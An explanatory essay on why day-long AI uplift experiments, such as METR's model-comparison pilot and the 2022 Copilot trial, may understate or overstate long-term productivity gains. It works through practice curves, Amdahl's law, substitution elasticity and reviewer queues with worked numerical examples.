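# Why hours-long uplift sessions may misestimate long-horizon AI assistance

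## What an hours-long uplift session measures

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve, compared with a stated alternative. Researchers often measure it in uplift sessions, which are experiments lasting up to about a working day. They give people a task that takes minutes or hours, let some of them use an AI system (or a better one than the rest have), and compare the results. Forecasters and safety evaluators use these results to judge what AI will do over much longer periods, such as for a programmer over a year or a research group over several years. Some expect short sessions to understate the eventual gain, because participants have not yet learned the tool. Others expect them to overstate it, because a session leaves out the checking and coordinating that surround a task in real work. A third view, drawn from the history of electricity and computers, is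 that gains stay small until organisations rearrange their work, and then grow large.

### One session in detail

A recent example is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud wrote it up on 30 November. Participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an already trained AI model on new examples. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time, which counts the person's own working hours.

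Participants using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 runs had achieved after eight hours, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The 1.8 figure comes from comparing two curves, one for each model, that plot the quality of the best script so far against hours of human work. The Fable 5 curve reaches at 4.4 hours the quality that the Opus 4.6 curve reaches at eight, and 1.8 is the ratio of those times. It does not mean that the final script ran 1.8 times as fast, and it does not include whatever the Fable 5 users achieved in their remaining 3.6 hours. The ratio could well differ at another level of quality, since the first improvements to a slow program tend to come more easily than the later ones.

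Random assignment lets METR attribute the difference to the models. Because chance decides who gets which tool, the two groups are otherwise alike on average, including in skill, motivation and sleep. A small experiment can still end up with the better engineers in one group by luck, and the pilot used only one task. METR presents it as a trial run of a method and published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its research posts and does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole organisation. The 1.8 is therefore best read as a preliminary result.

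METR compared two AI models with each other, and this limits what the number can tell anyone about AI as such. Most experiments have a control group, people who do the same task without the thing under test. Here the Opus 4.6 users filled that place. To get from their result to the gain over having no AI at all, one would need to multiply:

time without AI ÷ time with Fable 5 = (time without AI ÷ time with Opus 4.6) × (time with Opus 4.6 ÷ time with Fable 5)

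The last factor is METR's 1.8. The pilot did not measure the factor before it, which is the speedup from Opus 4.6 over no AI. If Opus 4.6 users do this task twice as fast as people with no AI, Fable 5 users do it 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows people down, with a factor of 0.9, the total is about 1.6. The multiplication also assumes the same task, the same sort of people and the same height on the graph throughout. So the pilot estimates the speedup from replacing one model with a newer one. That is useful for tracking progress, but it is a smaller claim than "AI makes researchers 1.8 times faster".

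One practical reason to accept the smaller claim is that people would presumably agree to work with an older model more readily than with no model. METR (2026) reported in February that many more software developers were refusing to take part in its field experiments because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse are plausibly the ones who gain most from AI, and METR thought their refusals had probably lowered its estimate of the speed-up. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

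### Where the format came from

Earlier sessions did compare AI with no AI. An early and much simpler one, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before the general release of GitHub Copilot. Copilot suggested lines of code and whole functions while the programmer typed. The researchers believed this was the first controlled experiment on the productivity of AI tools in professional software development. Three of the four worked at GitHub or Microsoft Research, a possible conflict of interest, but the design was open and simple enough for others to judge.

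The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. The control group could use anything except Copilot, including internet search and the Q&A site Stack Overflow. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript, which takes the text of a browser's request and returns the text of the right reply without using a network. Each participant was timed from opening a personal copy of the assignment until the code first passed all twelve automatic tests, which participants could see but not change. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

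Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance differences in who took part, ran from 21% to 89%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Copilot users were an estimated 2.3 times as fast, with an interval from 1.3 to 9 times. Quoting the 55.8% alone therefore overstates how precisely 70 people's finishing times can measure the effect.

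The averages also leave out everyone who did not finish, ten people in the Copilot group and fifteen in the control group. If those who gave up were mostly slow, the real gap was larger than the published one, but we can't tell from the finishers' times alone. In a survey afterwards, the Copilot users guessed that the tool had raised their productivity by 35% on average. The control group had by then seen only a one-minute demonstration and also guessed 35%, which is a reason not to rely only on people's own estimates of how much a tool helps them.

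Peng and colleagues chose one standardised task because it gave a precise measure. They acknowledged that they had not studied programmers collaborating on large projects, or whether Copilot made the code better or worse. The pay scale also rewarded speed and gave nobody a reason to write code that a colleague could maintain. METR's pilot, four years later, looks more demanding in several respects. It lasted a working day, used a piece of real AI research work, and scored how far people got instead of whether they passed. But both studies randomly assigned participants, timed them on a fixed task, and compared the groups when the time ended.

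### What the number is a number of

Statisticians call the quantity that a study aims to estimate its estimand. A full description of an estimand specifies the people, the task, the tool, the comparison and the period. For the Copilot experiment, it is roughly the difference in time to complete a toy web server between freelancers with Copilot and a minute's instruction and those with ordinary internet access, among freelancers hired on Upwork in mid-2022 who complete the task. "Copilot makes programmers 55.8% faster" omits nearly all of these details. Peng and colleagues noted that 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical occupations earned $464.8 billion in 2021, about 2% of the country's output, and that a 55.8% gain across all of them, if it held, would mean large savings. This calculation applies a quantity measured over an hour or two on one exercise to years of work on everything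 those people do.

The choice of task can move the answer a good deal even when every measurement is right. METR (2026), in a piece on task substitution, separated three meanings of uplift. Uplift on old tasks concerns the work that filled a typical day before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks concerns what fills the day afterwards, when people have shifted their hours towards different things. Uplift in value lies between the two, and METR gives reasons to expect this order:

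uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

For example, suppose someone used to spend four hours a day programming and four on correspondence, and AI makes the programming four times as fast and the correspondence no faster. The old day's work now takes one hour plus four, so uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. But because programming is now faster, this person takes on more of it, and the new day has six hours of programming and two of correspondence. Without AI, that work would have taken 24 hours plus two, so uplift on new tasks is 26 ÷ 8, or about 3.3. Both figures are correct, but the person is not 3.3 times as valuable, because much of the extra programming was not worth doing when it took four times as long. A session with a fixed task excludes this shift and measures only the speedup on the task the researchers picked, which here might have been 4 (programming)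 or 1 (correspondence).

Time brings in a further set of distinctions, and the rest of the subject turns on them. Three quantities need separate names.

The session speed-up is the time a task takes without the AI divided by the time it takes with it, as measured in an uplift session. A value of 2 means that people with AI took half as long, and a value below 1 means that the AI slowed them down. In the Copilot experiment, the speed-up was 161 ÷ 71, or 2.3. METR's 1.8 is the same kind of ratio, but its baseline is time with Opus 4.6 instead of time without AI.

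The practised speed-up is the same ratio once users have worked with the tool long enough to stop improving. One minute of video does not bring anyone to that point, and eight hours may not either. A session could still produce the right value if the participants happened to have nothing left to learn about the tool, but researchers could not tell this from the session's data. They would have to measure the participants again later. When a session compares two models, participants may also know one model better than the other, and the ratio then reflects familiarity as well as the quality of the models.

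The delivered gain is the change in the finished, usable output of a person, team or firm after review, rework and coordination. After code passes its tests, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. Colleagues then do a code review, where they read the change, ask for corrections and decide whether to accept it. In the Copilot experiment, each participant's code stayed in a private folder that only the researchers could see, and the measurement ended at the twelfth test, so no colleague had to understand the code or fix it a month later.

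Measuring the delivered gain usually takes another kind of study, because researchers can seldom randomly assign whole firms to adopt AI or not. A common substitute is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a group that did not. If adopters went from 10 finished features a month to 14 while the others went from 10 to 11, the tool's estimated effect is three extra features a month. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and firms that rush to adopt AI may well differ from firms that wait.

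A session measures only one of these quantities, the session speed-up. A measured speed-up of 2 is consistent with practice later raising the ratio to 3, and also with people having already gained all they ever will. It is also consistent with a team delivering no more than before, because its reviewers were fully booked before the tool arrived and faster programming only lengthens their queue. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the 2 but would not help anyone decide between these cases.

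### How well people use AI now, and how well they will

The people who run such experiments know this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. (An RCT, or randomised controlled trial, randomly assigns participants to a treatment group or a control group.) The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common subject, and seven studies aimed at least partly to test whether AI could help someone do serious harm.

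One interviewee, from an independent research institution, complained that people conflate two questions. The first is "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" The second, which safety decisions often depend on, is how well people will do if a company launches this model and they become much better at using AI over the next few years. A session measures the first, while the second is much closer to the practised speed-up. An interviewee at an AI company said that a complete novice may show little uplift simply because they don't know how to use the tool, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another interviewee pointed out that even repeating the same study on the same people half a year later would give a different result, because they would have become more familiar with AI.

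These are opinions from a narrow sample. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, some of them recommended by other experts, and interviewed 16. Most of the interviewees were American, and only one came from an AI company. The interviews show that practitioners take the distinction seriously, but they include no estimate of how much the two answers differ.

The interviewees' proposed remedies mostly address differences between participants. Researchers can test people's skill with AI when they recruit them, give everyone some training, or make sure that random assignment spreads experienced users evenly across the groups. These steps give a cleaner answer to the first question. Waiting for people to learn creates other problems, such as the possibility that the model may change during the study. One interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, with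 the earlier version no longer available, and warned that such a change during a three-month study would leave researchers comparing unlike things.

Many decisions rest on evaluations of this sort. AI companies have tied safety measures to evaluation results in published policies, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require companies to report theirs publicly. *AI and the future of work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Forecasters want more such data. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes timing engineers with the latest AI on about 50 tasks of about an hour each, for roughly $10,000 per new model.

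When a company is deciding whether to release a model, nobody has two years' practice with it, so no experiment could recruit such a person, however long its sessions. The company has to estimate how much the model would help a practiced user from a session's result and some account of how people improve.

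## The case that short sessions understate: people improve with practice

Random assignment can make two groups alike in skill and motivation, but it cannot make people as experienced at working with AI as they are at working without it. In an experiment that compares the two, the control group does the task much as they have done such tasks for years. The AI group has to learn during the session what to ask for, how much background to supply, when to trust an answer, and when to give up and do the job by hand. The time they spend learning this reduces the measured benefit of AI.

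Those who make this argument conclude that the speed-up measured in a short session is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much AI will eventually help people. A session could even show AI slowing people down when it would make the same people faster within weeks.

Almost everyone agrees that new users of a tool improve, but they disagree about how much and how soon the improvement stops. The control group may improve too, since an experimental task is often new to everybody, so the effect of practice on the speed-up depends on how much more the AI users have left to learn. The argument is also weaker when the comparison group has AI. In METR's pilot both groups used a model, and if practice cut everyone's time by the same proportion, the 1.8 figure would not change.

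To measure how much people improve, one needs a practice curve, a graph or formula that shows how the time a task takes falls as someone repeats it.

### The power law of practice

The formula that psychologists have used most is the power law of practice:

T(n) = a + b·n^(−α)

T(n) is how long the nth attempt takes, where n = 1 is the first. The constant a is the asymptote, the time that T(n) approaches but does not fall below. The constant b is the part of the time that practice can remove, so the first attempt takes a + b. The exponent α (alpha) is a positive number that sets how fast the removable part shrinks, and n^(−α) means 1/n^α.

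Every doubling of n multiplies the removable part by 2^(−α). If α is 0.4, that factor is about 0.76, so a person's removable time falls by 24% between the first attempt and the second, and by another 24% between the 100th and the 200th. The control group's time is treated as fixed because people who have done a job a thousand times need a thousand more repetitions to make the proportional gain that a beginner makes with one.

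The law is older than its usual attribution. Snoddy found the pattern in 1926 in people who traced a shape while seeing it only in a mirror, although he measured errors instead of times. A Dutch researcher, de Jong, found it for task times in 1957. Two years later, the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman showed that it fitted a range of tasks, including card sorting, adding digits and operating a lathe, and offered an explanation. His best-known data came from cigar making. Textbooks and websites have misreported that study, in one case as a study of a single cigar roller in Cuba, so Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, checked his article and doctoral thesis. They found that he had studied ten women with different amounts of experience operating cigar-making machines. Even those who had made more than ten million cigars were still getting very slightly faster.

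Compared with that figure, an eight-hour trial is short. But the ten women differed in experience, so the curve partly compares different people. Slow workers may also have left the job long before making ten million cigars, in which case some of the apparent improvement would be a selection effect.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom made the power law of practice famous in a chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). The law had been seen as describing mainly physical skills, and they wanted to show that it held for practice of all kinds. A year later, their *Learning by Chunking* (1982) described a computer model of why the law might hold. They tested the model on a task with ten lights and ten buttons, in which people press the buttons that match whichever lights are on. The lights can appear in 1,023 combinations, and earlier research had found that people's improvement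 on the task followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials.

In their model, a person begins by dealing with each light separately and gradually learns to treat groups of lights as single units, or chunks. People learn small patterns early because they see them often. Larger chunks save more time when they apply, but they take much longer to learn because any particular large pattern is rare. A simulation of 72,633 trials based on these principles also produced a power-law curve.

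Rosenbloom and Newell wrote the law without an asymptote, as T = B·N^(−α). This makes little difference for lights and buttons, but it would make a forecast of AI's effect nonsensical, because the predicted time falls towards zero and the speed-up after practice grows without limit. The forecast depends almost entirely on the asymptote a, which is hard to estimate from the early part of a practice curve.

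There is some direct evidence that people can take a long time to master a new tool. In *Observation, description, and prediction of long-term learning on a keyboarding task*, five people learned to type 18 characters on a chord keyboard, on which the typist presses several keys at once for each character, and then practised for about 60 hours. Their speed rose quickly at first, then more slowly, and had not reached a stable peak when the study ended. Sixty hours is more than seven times the length of METR's session, but the study was small and a keyboard is much simpler to learn than an AI agent.

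### Wright's curve for factories

Organisations seem to improve in a similar way. T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a paper in 1936 that related the cost of an aeroplane to the number already built. On logarithmic scales his graphs were roughly straight lines, which is what a power law without an asymptote looks like. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gave the rule of thumb that later studies of aircraft assembly produced. The fourth plane took only 80% as much direct labour as the second, and the same reduction followed each further doubling. In the formula above, that corresponds to an α of about 0.32. (Wright's own hypothesis, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, concerned the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, a slightly different quantity.)

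The B-17 bomber is among the best-documented cases. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that the first five planes of the mass-produced version, which Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. A simple power-law fit gives a 27.9% fall in hours per airframe for every doubling of total output.

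The ninefold improvement at the Seattle plant after 1941 is weak evidence that a company adopting AI will improve as much. Monthly output at the plant rose from 5 planes to 362 over the same period, so the gains from experience are hard to separate from the advantages of producing on a large scale. The end of the programme also suggests that experience does not explain all of the improvement. By December 1944 Boeing was cutting production, and labour per airframe had risen again to 21,357 hours, although the plant's cumulative output of B-17s was higher than ever.

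Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, pointed out that Wright avoided the term "learning curve". Only one of Wright's three explanations for falling costs was clearly about an organisation learning, and the other two also fit economies of scale. The Boston Consulting Group later built a business on the idea, asserting that costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output and that the decline never stops. Thompson argued that this stronger claim lacked direct evidence. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American production in the Second World War to separate the causes, since demand for weapons then depended more on the war than on their price. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to a separate trend over time.

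Researchers who follow AI users for a year will find it hard to tell whether practice or better models raised the users' output. Users gain practice during the same months in which the models improve, and either change would produce much the same rise.

### An invented example

Suppose a certain kind of task takes an experienced person 120 minutes without AI, and that this time no longer changes. With AI, the same person follows a power curve:

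T(n) = 60 + 90·n^(−0.4)

These numbers are made up, and only the shape of the curve comes from the research above. The first task with AI takes 60 + 90, or 150 minutes, compared with 120 minutes without it. The session speed-up is therefore 120 ÷ 150, or 0.8, and a study that stopped here would find that AI slows people down. The second task takes about 128 minutes, and the third takes about 118, slightly less than without AI. The tenth takes 96 minutes and the hundredth about 74. With more practice, the time approaches 60 minutes, so the practised speed-up is 120 ÷ 60, or 2.

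The first three tasks take 396 minutes (6.6 hours). A fourth would bring the total to nearly eight and a half hours, so a session of one working day has room for only three. Researchers who pooled those three would report a speed-up of 360 ÷ 396, or 0.91, which is a slowdown. To reach the hundredth task, this person would need about 138 hours, or a little over 17 eight-hour days of doing nothing else. On these numbers, the practice argument is right, because the session's result has even the direction of the effect wrong, although the researchers made no mistake.

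The example also favors short sessions by including three tasks. The Copilot experiment and METR's pilot gave each participant only one, which provides a single point on the practice curve and can't show how much people improve from one task to the next.

### A different curve through the same three times

The power law has a rival. An exponential practice curve has the form

T(n) = a + b·r^(n−1)

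where r is a number between 0 and 1, and a and b mean what they did before. On this curve each attempt removes the same fraction of the removable time that is left. If r is 0.468, the fraction is 53%, on the second attempt and on the fiftieth alike. On the power curve the fraction shrinks. With α at 0.4, the second attempt removes 24% of the removable time and the third 15%, while the eleventh removes less than 4%. Exponential learners therefore finish learning early, and power-law learners are never quite done.

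In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort found that exponential curves fitted individual people's data better, and that the power law fitted better only after researchers had averaged data from many people. Rosenbaum and Janczyk report that the two earlier teams who had checked both individual and averaged data found the same. The results of a 2007 repeat of Snoddy's mirror-tracing task, which looked at 16 people individually, also agreed.

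Averaging across users can make learning appear to slow down as a power law would, even when each user learns at a constant rate. Suppose two users each start with 90 removable minutes, and with each task one sheds 60% of what remains while the other sheds 5%. Their average removable time drops by about a third after the first task. By the tenth, it falls by only about 5% per task, because the quick learner has almost nothing left to shed.

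The average seems a fair measure of how much a whole workforce gains over the period studied. Extrapolating from it is riskier, because a power curve fitted to the early tasks can keep falling long after every person has levelled off.

In the invented example, this exponential curve gives the same first three times as the power curve:

T(n) = 109 + 41·0.468^(n−1)

The drop from the first task to the second is about 21.8 minutes and the next drop is about 10.2, so the ratio r is 10.2 ÷ 21.8, or 0.468. If every later drop shrinks by the same ratio, the drops total 21.8 ÷ (1 − 0.468), or 41 minutes. Subtracting 41 from 150 leaves an asymptote of 109 minutes.

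| Task | Power curve, minutes | Speed-up | Exponential curve, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 150 | 0.80 | 150 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 128 | 0.94 | 128 | 0.94 |
| 3rd | 118 | 1.02 | 118 | 1.02 |
| 4th | 112 | 1.07 | 113 | 1.06 |
| 10th | 96 | 1.25 | 109 | 1.10 |
| 100th | 74 | 1.62 | 109 | 1.10 |
| Limit | 60 | 2.00 | 109 | 1.10 |

A day-long session would produce the same three measured times on either curve, yet the speed-up after practice is 2 on one and 1.1 on the other. The session understates the eventual gain in both cases, so the practice argument is right about the direction of the error. But we can't use it to estimate the size of the gain, and a company deciding how to use or restrict a model would presumably act differently if the model doubled people's speed than if it raised their speed by 10%.

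More tasks would help to tell the two curves apart, but more participants would not. On the fourth task the curves differ by less than two minutes, which ordinary variation between people would hide, but on the tenth they differ by 13 minutes. Someone on the power curve reaches the tenth task after about 18.5 hours, or a little over two working days. Even then, a person might follow the power curve for twenty tasks and stop improving at 87 minutes per task, which a ten-task study could not detect.

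A theory of learning doesn't settle which curve to use either. Crossman thought that people try out methods more or less at random and keep whichever is fastest so far, so improvements become rarer as the method gets better. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated this kind of search in 2,000 runs of 2,000 trials each. They counted how often improvements occurred at each stage, and both curves fitted the counts almost perfectly. Three real trials are too few to tell the curves apart when millions of simulated ones weren't enough.

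Evans, Brown and colleagues later objected, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, that both formulas make improvement slow down steadily from the first attempt, while real learners sometimes start slowly and then speed up. They added a delay to the formulas, and the delayed exponential did best in what they describe as a clear majority of the kinds of experiment they examined. This supports the practice argument in one respect, because participants who show no improvement over a day with an AI tool may still be in the slow stretch before learning speeds up, though they may also have reached their limit.

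### Plateaus, dips and leaps

All these formulas describe someone who improves smoothly at one way of doing a task, but people also change the way they do it. Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, argued that irregularities in a person's progress can mark periods when that person is inventing a new method. Performance stays level for a while (a plateau), gets worse as the person tries something unfamiliar (a dip), and then jumps above its old level (a leap). They reexamined two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that ended in leaps.

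Complex tasks give people more room to discover new strategies. In *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, Destefano and Gray studied nine players of Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists use to research skill. The players' average performance rose smoothly, but it did not represent any one player's progress. Destefano and Gray acknowledged that stress, motivation and the time of day can make performance uneven, but they argued that some of the unevenness comes from learning, and that averaging it away hides the players' discoveries.

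A slump can have other causes. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a learner's progress on a simple assembly task over a relatively long period and traced one slump to a mismatch between the learner's skill level and the surroundings in which they worked. AI users could have a similar slump if their habits outgrow the way their workplace assigns and checks tasks.

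An AI tool could produce a leap. For example, a programmer might use an assistant only to complete lines of code, with times that have settled at 96 minutes. The programmer then starts handing whole tasks to an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. The first attempts go badly because the instructions leave out things the programmer has always taken for granted, and the time goes back up to 130 minutes. A few weeks later it is 45 minutes, well below the power curve's 60-minute limit. The formula's *a* was only the limit of one method, so a researcher who fitted the earlier times perfectly would still have failed to predict the later ones.

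A session might take place during such a person's plateau or dip, and would then understate the eventual gain. Researchers could try to make the leap happen sooner by teaching everyone the better method first, but people who are taught the method may not improve in the same way as people who find it themselves. Anglim (2011) found that the breaks in performance when people change strategy on instruction differ from those when they change it on their own.

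Leaps to a better method strengthen the practice argument less than they may seem to, because the claim that users will eventually make one is compatible with any session result. A power curve makes a prediction that later data could refute. Many people also spend years on a plateau with a method that works well enough. Including leaps in a forecast would require knowing how often users make them, and fitting a curve to a session can't provide that.

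### Delegating is not one fixed task

The chapter in Anderson's volume describes the power law as concerning "the time to achieve a fixed task", and the law's standard form assumes that quality stays about the same. The cigar and light-pattern tasks meet these conditions. Someone who delegates work to an AI agent, however, asks for something different each time, gets results of varying quality, and may be using a different model within months.

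This need not rule the law out. Rosenbaum and Janczyk mention research showing that it also fitted the time Isaac Asimov took to write his books, which were long projects that differed from one another. The chunking theory suggests that people should quickly learn the parts of delegation that recur in nearly every task, such as stating what a finished result looks like or noticing when an agent has reported success too early. Users will take much longer to accumulate lessons that apply only to a rare combination of program, request and model, which may never recur. Learning to delegate would then bring fast early gains followed by slow improvement over a very long period, but this extrapolates from a task with lights and buttons, and I would not put much weight on it.

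Time is a poor measure of some skills. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who practises a slow movement for years does not try to finish it sooner. Experienced AI users may likewise spend the time they save on better work, and a practice curve measured in minutes would then understate their improvement. Practice also cannot shorten the time an agent takes to do its share. If that takes 40 minutes, even a perfect user will wait 40 minutes, unless they learn to run several agents at once, which is again a change of method.

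New models may matter most. A better model can lower the task time that users eventually reach with practice, but it can also make some of what they have learned useless. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft maker's experience depreciated over time and that only some of it carried over from one model of aeroplane to the next. If the same holds for AI, many users will never get near the end of any practice curve. In the invented example, someone who does such a task once a week reaches the thirteenth after three months and finishes it in about 92 minutes, a speed-up of 1.3. If a new model then undoes part of this progress, the practised speed-up of 2 overstates how much AI helps this person.

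## The case that short sessions overstate: the rest of the work does not speed up

The practice argument is about how much faster people will do one step of the work once they know the tool. The opposing argument is that even when that step gets faster, the work around it does not. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, describe an imaginary software team that has just adopted an AI coding assistant. The first quarterly report shows more code, more features and more completed tickets. Six months later the bug-fix requests are larger, the review queues are longer, and senior engineers spend more of their time repairing code that looked fine when they first saw it. The programmers did get faster, but the team still has to review, test, merge and maintain what they write.

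Critics argue that short sessions overstate AI's benefit because they leave out the work that follows. Researchers pick a task that one person can finish alone in a few hours, often the kind AI helps with most, and stop measuring before anyone else has to use the result. Integration costs, meaning the time and money needed to check AI output, fit it into existing work and change procedures around it, come later and often fall on somebody else. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same point about software companies, where product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes delayed new products long before AI. It cites Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

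The 55.8% figure from the Copilot experiment, a short exercise, became the most-repeated productivity number in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) surveyed. Another review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), counted 105 sources on short-term productivity and only 8 on long-term productivity. With so little long-term evidence, the argument that short sessions overstate uplift has relied heavily on reasoning about how the steps of a job fit together.

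### Amdahl's law

Computer designers had a version of this dispute in the 1960s. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued against the view that the future lay in linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were what he called housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping would therefore limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential speed, however many processors worked on the rest.

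Amdahl's paper gives no formula, but the one that now carries his name takes only a few lines to derive. Let a piece of work take one unit of time. Let p be the share of that time spent on the step that gets faster, and s the factor by which it gets faster. The other steps still take 1 − p, and the faster step now takes p/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

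If writing code takes 30% of the working time and AI makes it three times as fast, the total time falls to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of what it was, an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. A session that timed only the writing would measure a threefold speed-up. A 200% gain on the step has become a 25% gain overall, so the pass-through, the share of a task-level gain that survives into finished output, is one eighth. Even an AI that wrote the code instantly would raise the overall speed-up only to 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a more extreme example in which generating designs 20 times as fast speeds up accepted changes by a factor of only 1.235, which matches the same calculation with generation taking a fifth of the time.

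In *The AI productivity gap*, Roche (2026) made up a plausible timetable for a senior developer's eight-hour day at a large technology company. AI cuts the time spent writing new code from 1.5 hours to half an hour, and reading and debugging from 1.5 hours to one. Meetings, design, code reviews, paperwork and mentoring take as long as before, and testing and deployment grow from 30 minutes to 45 because there is more new code to test. The day's work now takes 6.75 hours, a speed-up of about 1.19 times. For a junior developer, who spends more of the day writing code, the speed-up is 1.33 times.

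The numbers are invented, but the extra quarter of an hour of testing illustrates how faster writing can make the other steps longer. Amdahl's formula holds those steps constant, so the overall speedup could be lower than 1.25.

The formula also treats work as a single sequence. In a real project, several steps happen at once, and the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster generator may save no time if its output was already finished before a mandatory review slot. But a small step that everybody is waiting for can matter more than its hours suggest.

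### When more of one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every finished product needs the same mixture of work as before. If AI speeds up programming, though, a research group might replace some of its planning with programming by running ten quick experiments instead of carefully planning one. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how far more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Thomas Kwa, in a METR note, illustrates the two extremes with left and right shoes, where an extra left shoe is useless without an extra right one, and with butter and margarine, where extra margarine does nearly as well as extra butter.

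Kwa starts from a standard economic formula that combines the amounts of coding and other work into one total, with σ setting how they combine. If people divide their time between the two so as to produce as much as possible, the gain U works out as

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time that the work that sped up took before AI, and g is how many times faster that work has become. These are p and s in Amdahl's law. When σ is 0, the formula becomes 1 / (β/g + (1 − β)), which is Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the result approaches g^β as σ approaches 1.

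Suppose that AI triples the speed of half the work, so that β is 0.5 and g is 3.

| σ | Gain U | Time spent on the faster work afterwards | Highest possible gain, however large g is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.55 | 30% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 2.00 | 75% | no limit |

When σ is 0, people spend less time programming as it gets faster, because a quarter of the day is now enough to keep up with their other work. When σ is 2, they cut back on other work and program for three quarters of the day. A session measures g but gives no information about σ.

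The row for 0.25 uses the value that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated from data on software developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They model production as a chain of stages in which human work at later stages limits the gains from AI at earlier ones. Their σ applies between each stage's input from upstream and the human effort that follows, so applying it to half of a working day is only an illustration. A blog post with the same title, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), translates the estimate into Amdahl's law and treats human review as strictly sequential. For a tripling of speed, that assumption makes little difference (1.50 instead of 1.55), but it lowers the ceiling from 2.5 to 2. Kwa applied the formula to Anthropic's code output and argued for a σ of at least 0.5 there, so the right value is still in dispute.

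### The queue in front of the reviewer

Neither formula includes time spent waiting. A reviewer who can keep up with today's submissions may fall far behind when colleagues write faster, and a simple model shows how quickly this can happen.

Submissions arrive at random, and one reviewer takes them in the order they arrive. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so the expected time left in a review is the same however long it has already taken. The share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews is ρ (rho), and the average wait before a review begins, as a multiple of the average review time, is w.

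A new submission waits for everything ahead of it, and each item ahead takes one review time on average. So w equals the average number of submissions waiting or under review. That number must also equal the rate at which submissions arrive multiplied by how long each one stays, which comes to ρ(w + 1), because each stays for its wait plus its own review. Solving w = ρ(w + 1) gives

w = ρ / (1 − ρ)

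Suppose the reviewer works 40 hours a week, a review takes an hour on average, and colleagues submit 28 changes a week. Then ρ is 0.70 and the average wait is 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.3 hours. If AI raises submissions by 30%, ρ becomes 0.91 and the wait more than quadruples to 0.91 ÷ 0.09, or 10.1 hours. Another 10% increase in submissions would create slightly more than 40 hours of reviewing a week, and the queue would grow without limit.

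This example is weaker evidence for overstatement than it looks. With 91% of their time taken up, the reviewer still gets through everything, so the team delivers the full 30% more, about a working day later than it otherwise would. The delay matters mainly if someone is waiting to build on the change. Output stops rising only when the reviewer runs out of hours, at 40 ÷ 28, or 1.43 times the original amount.

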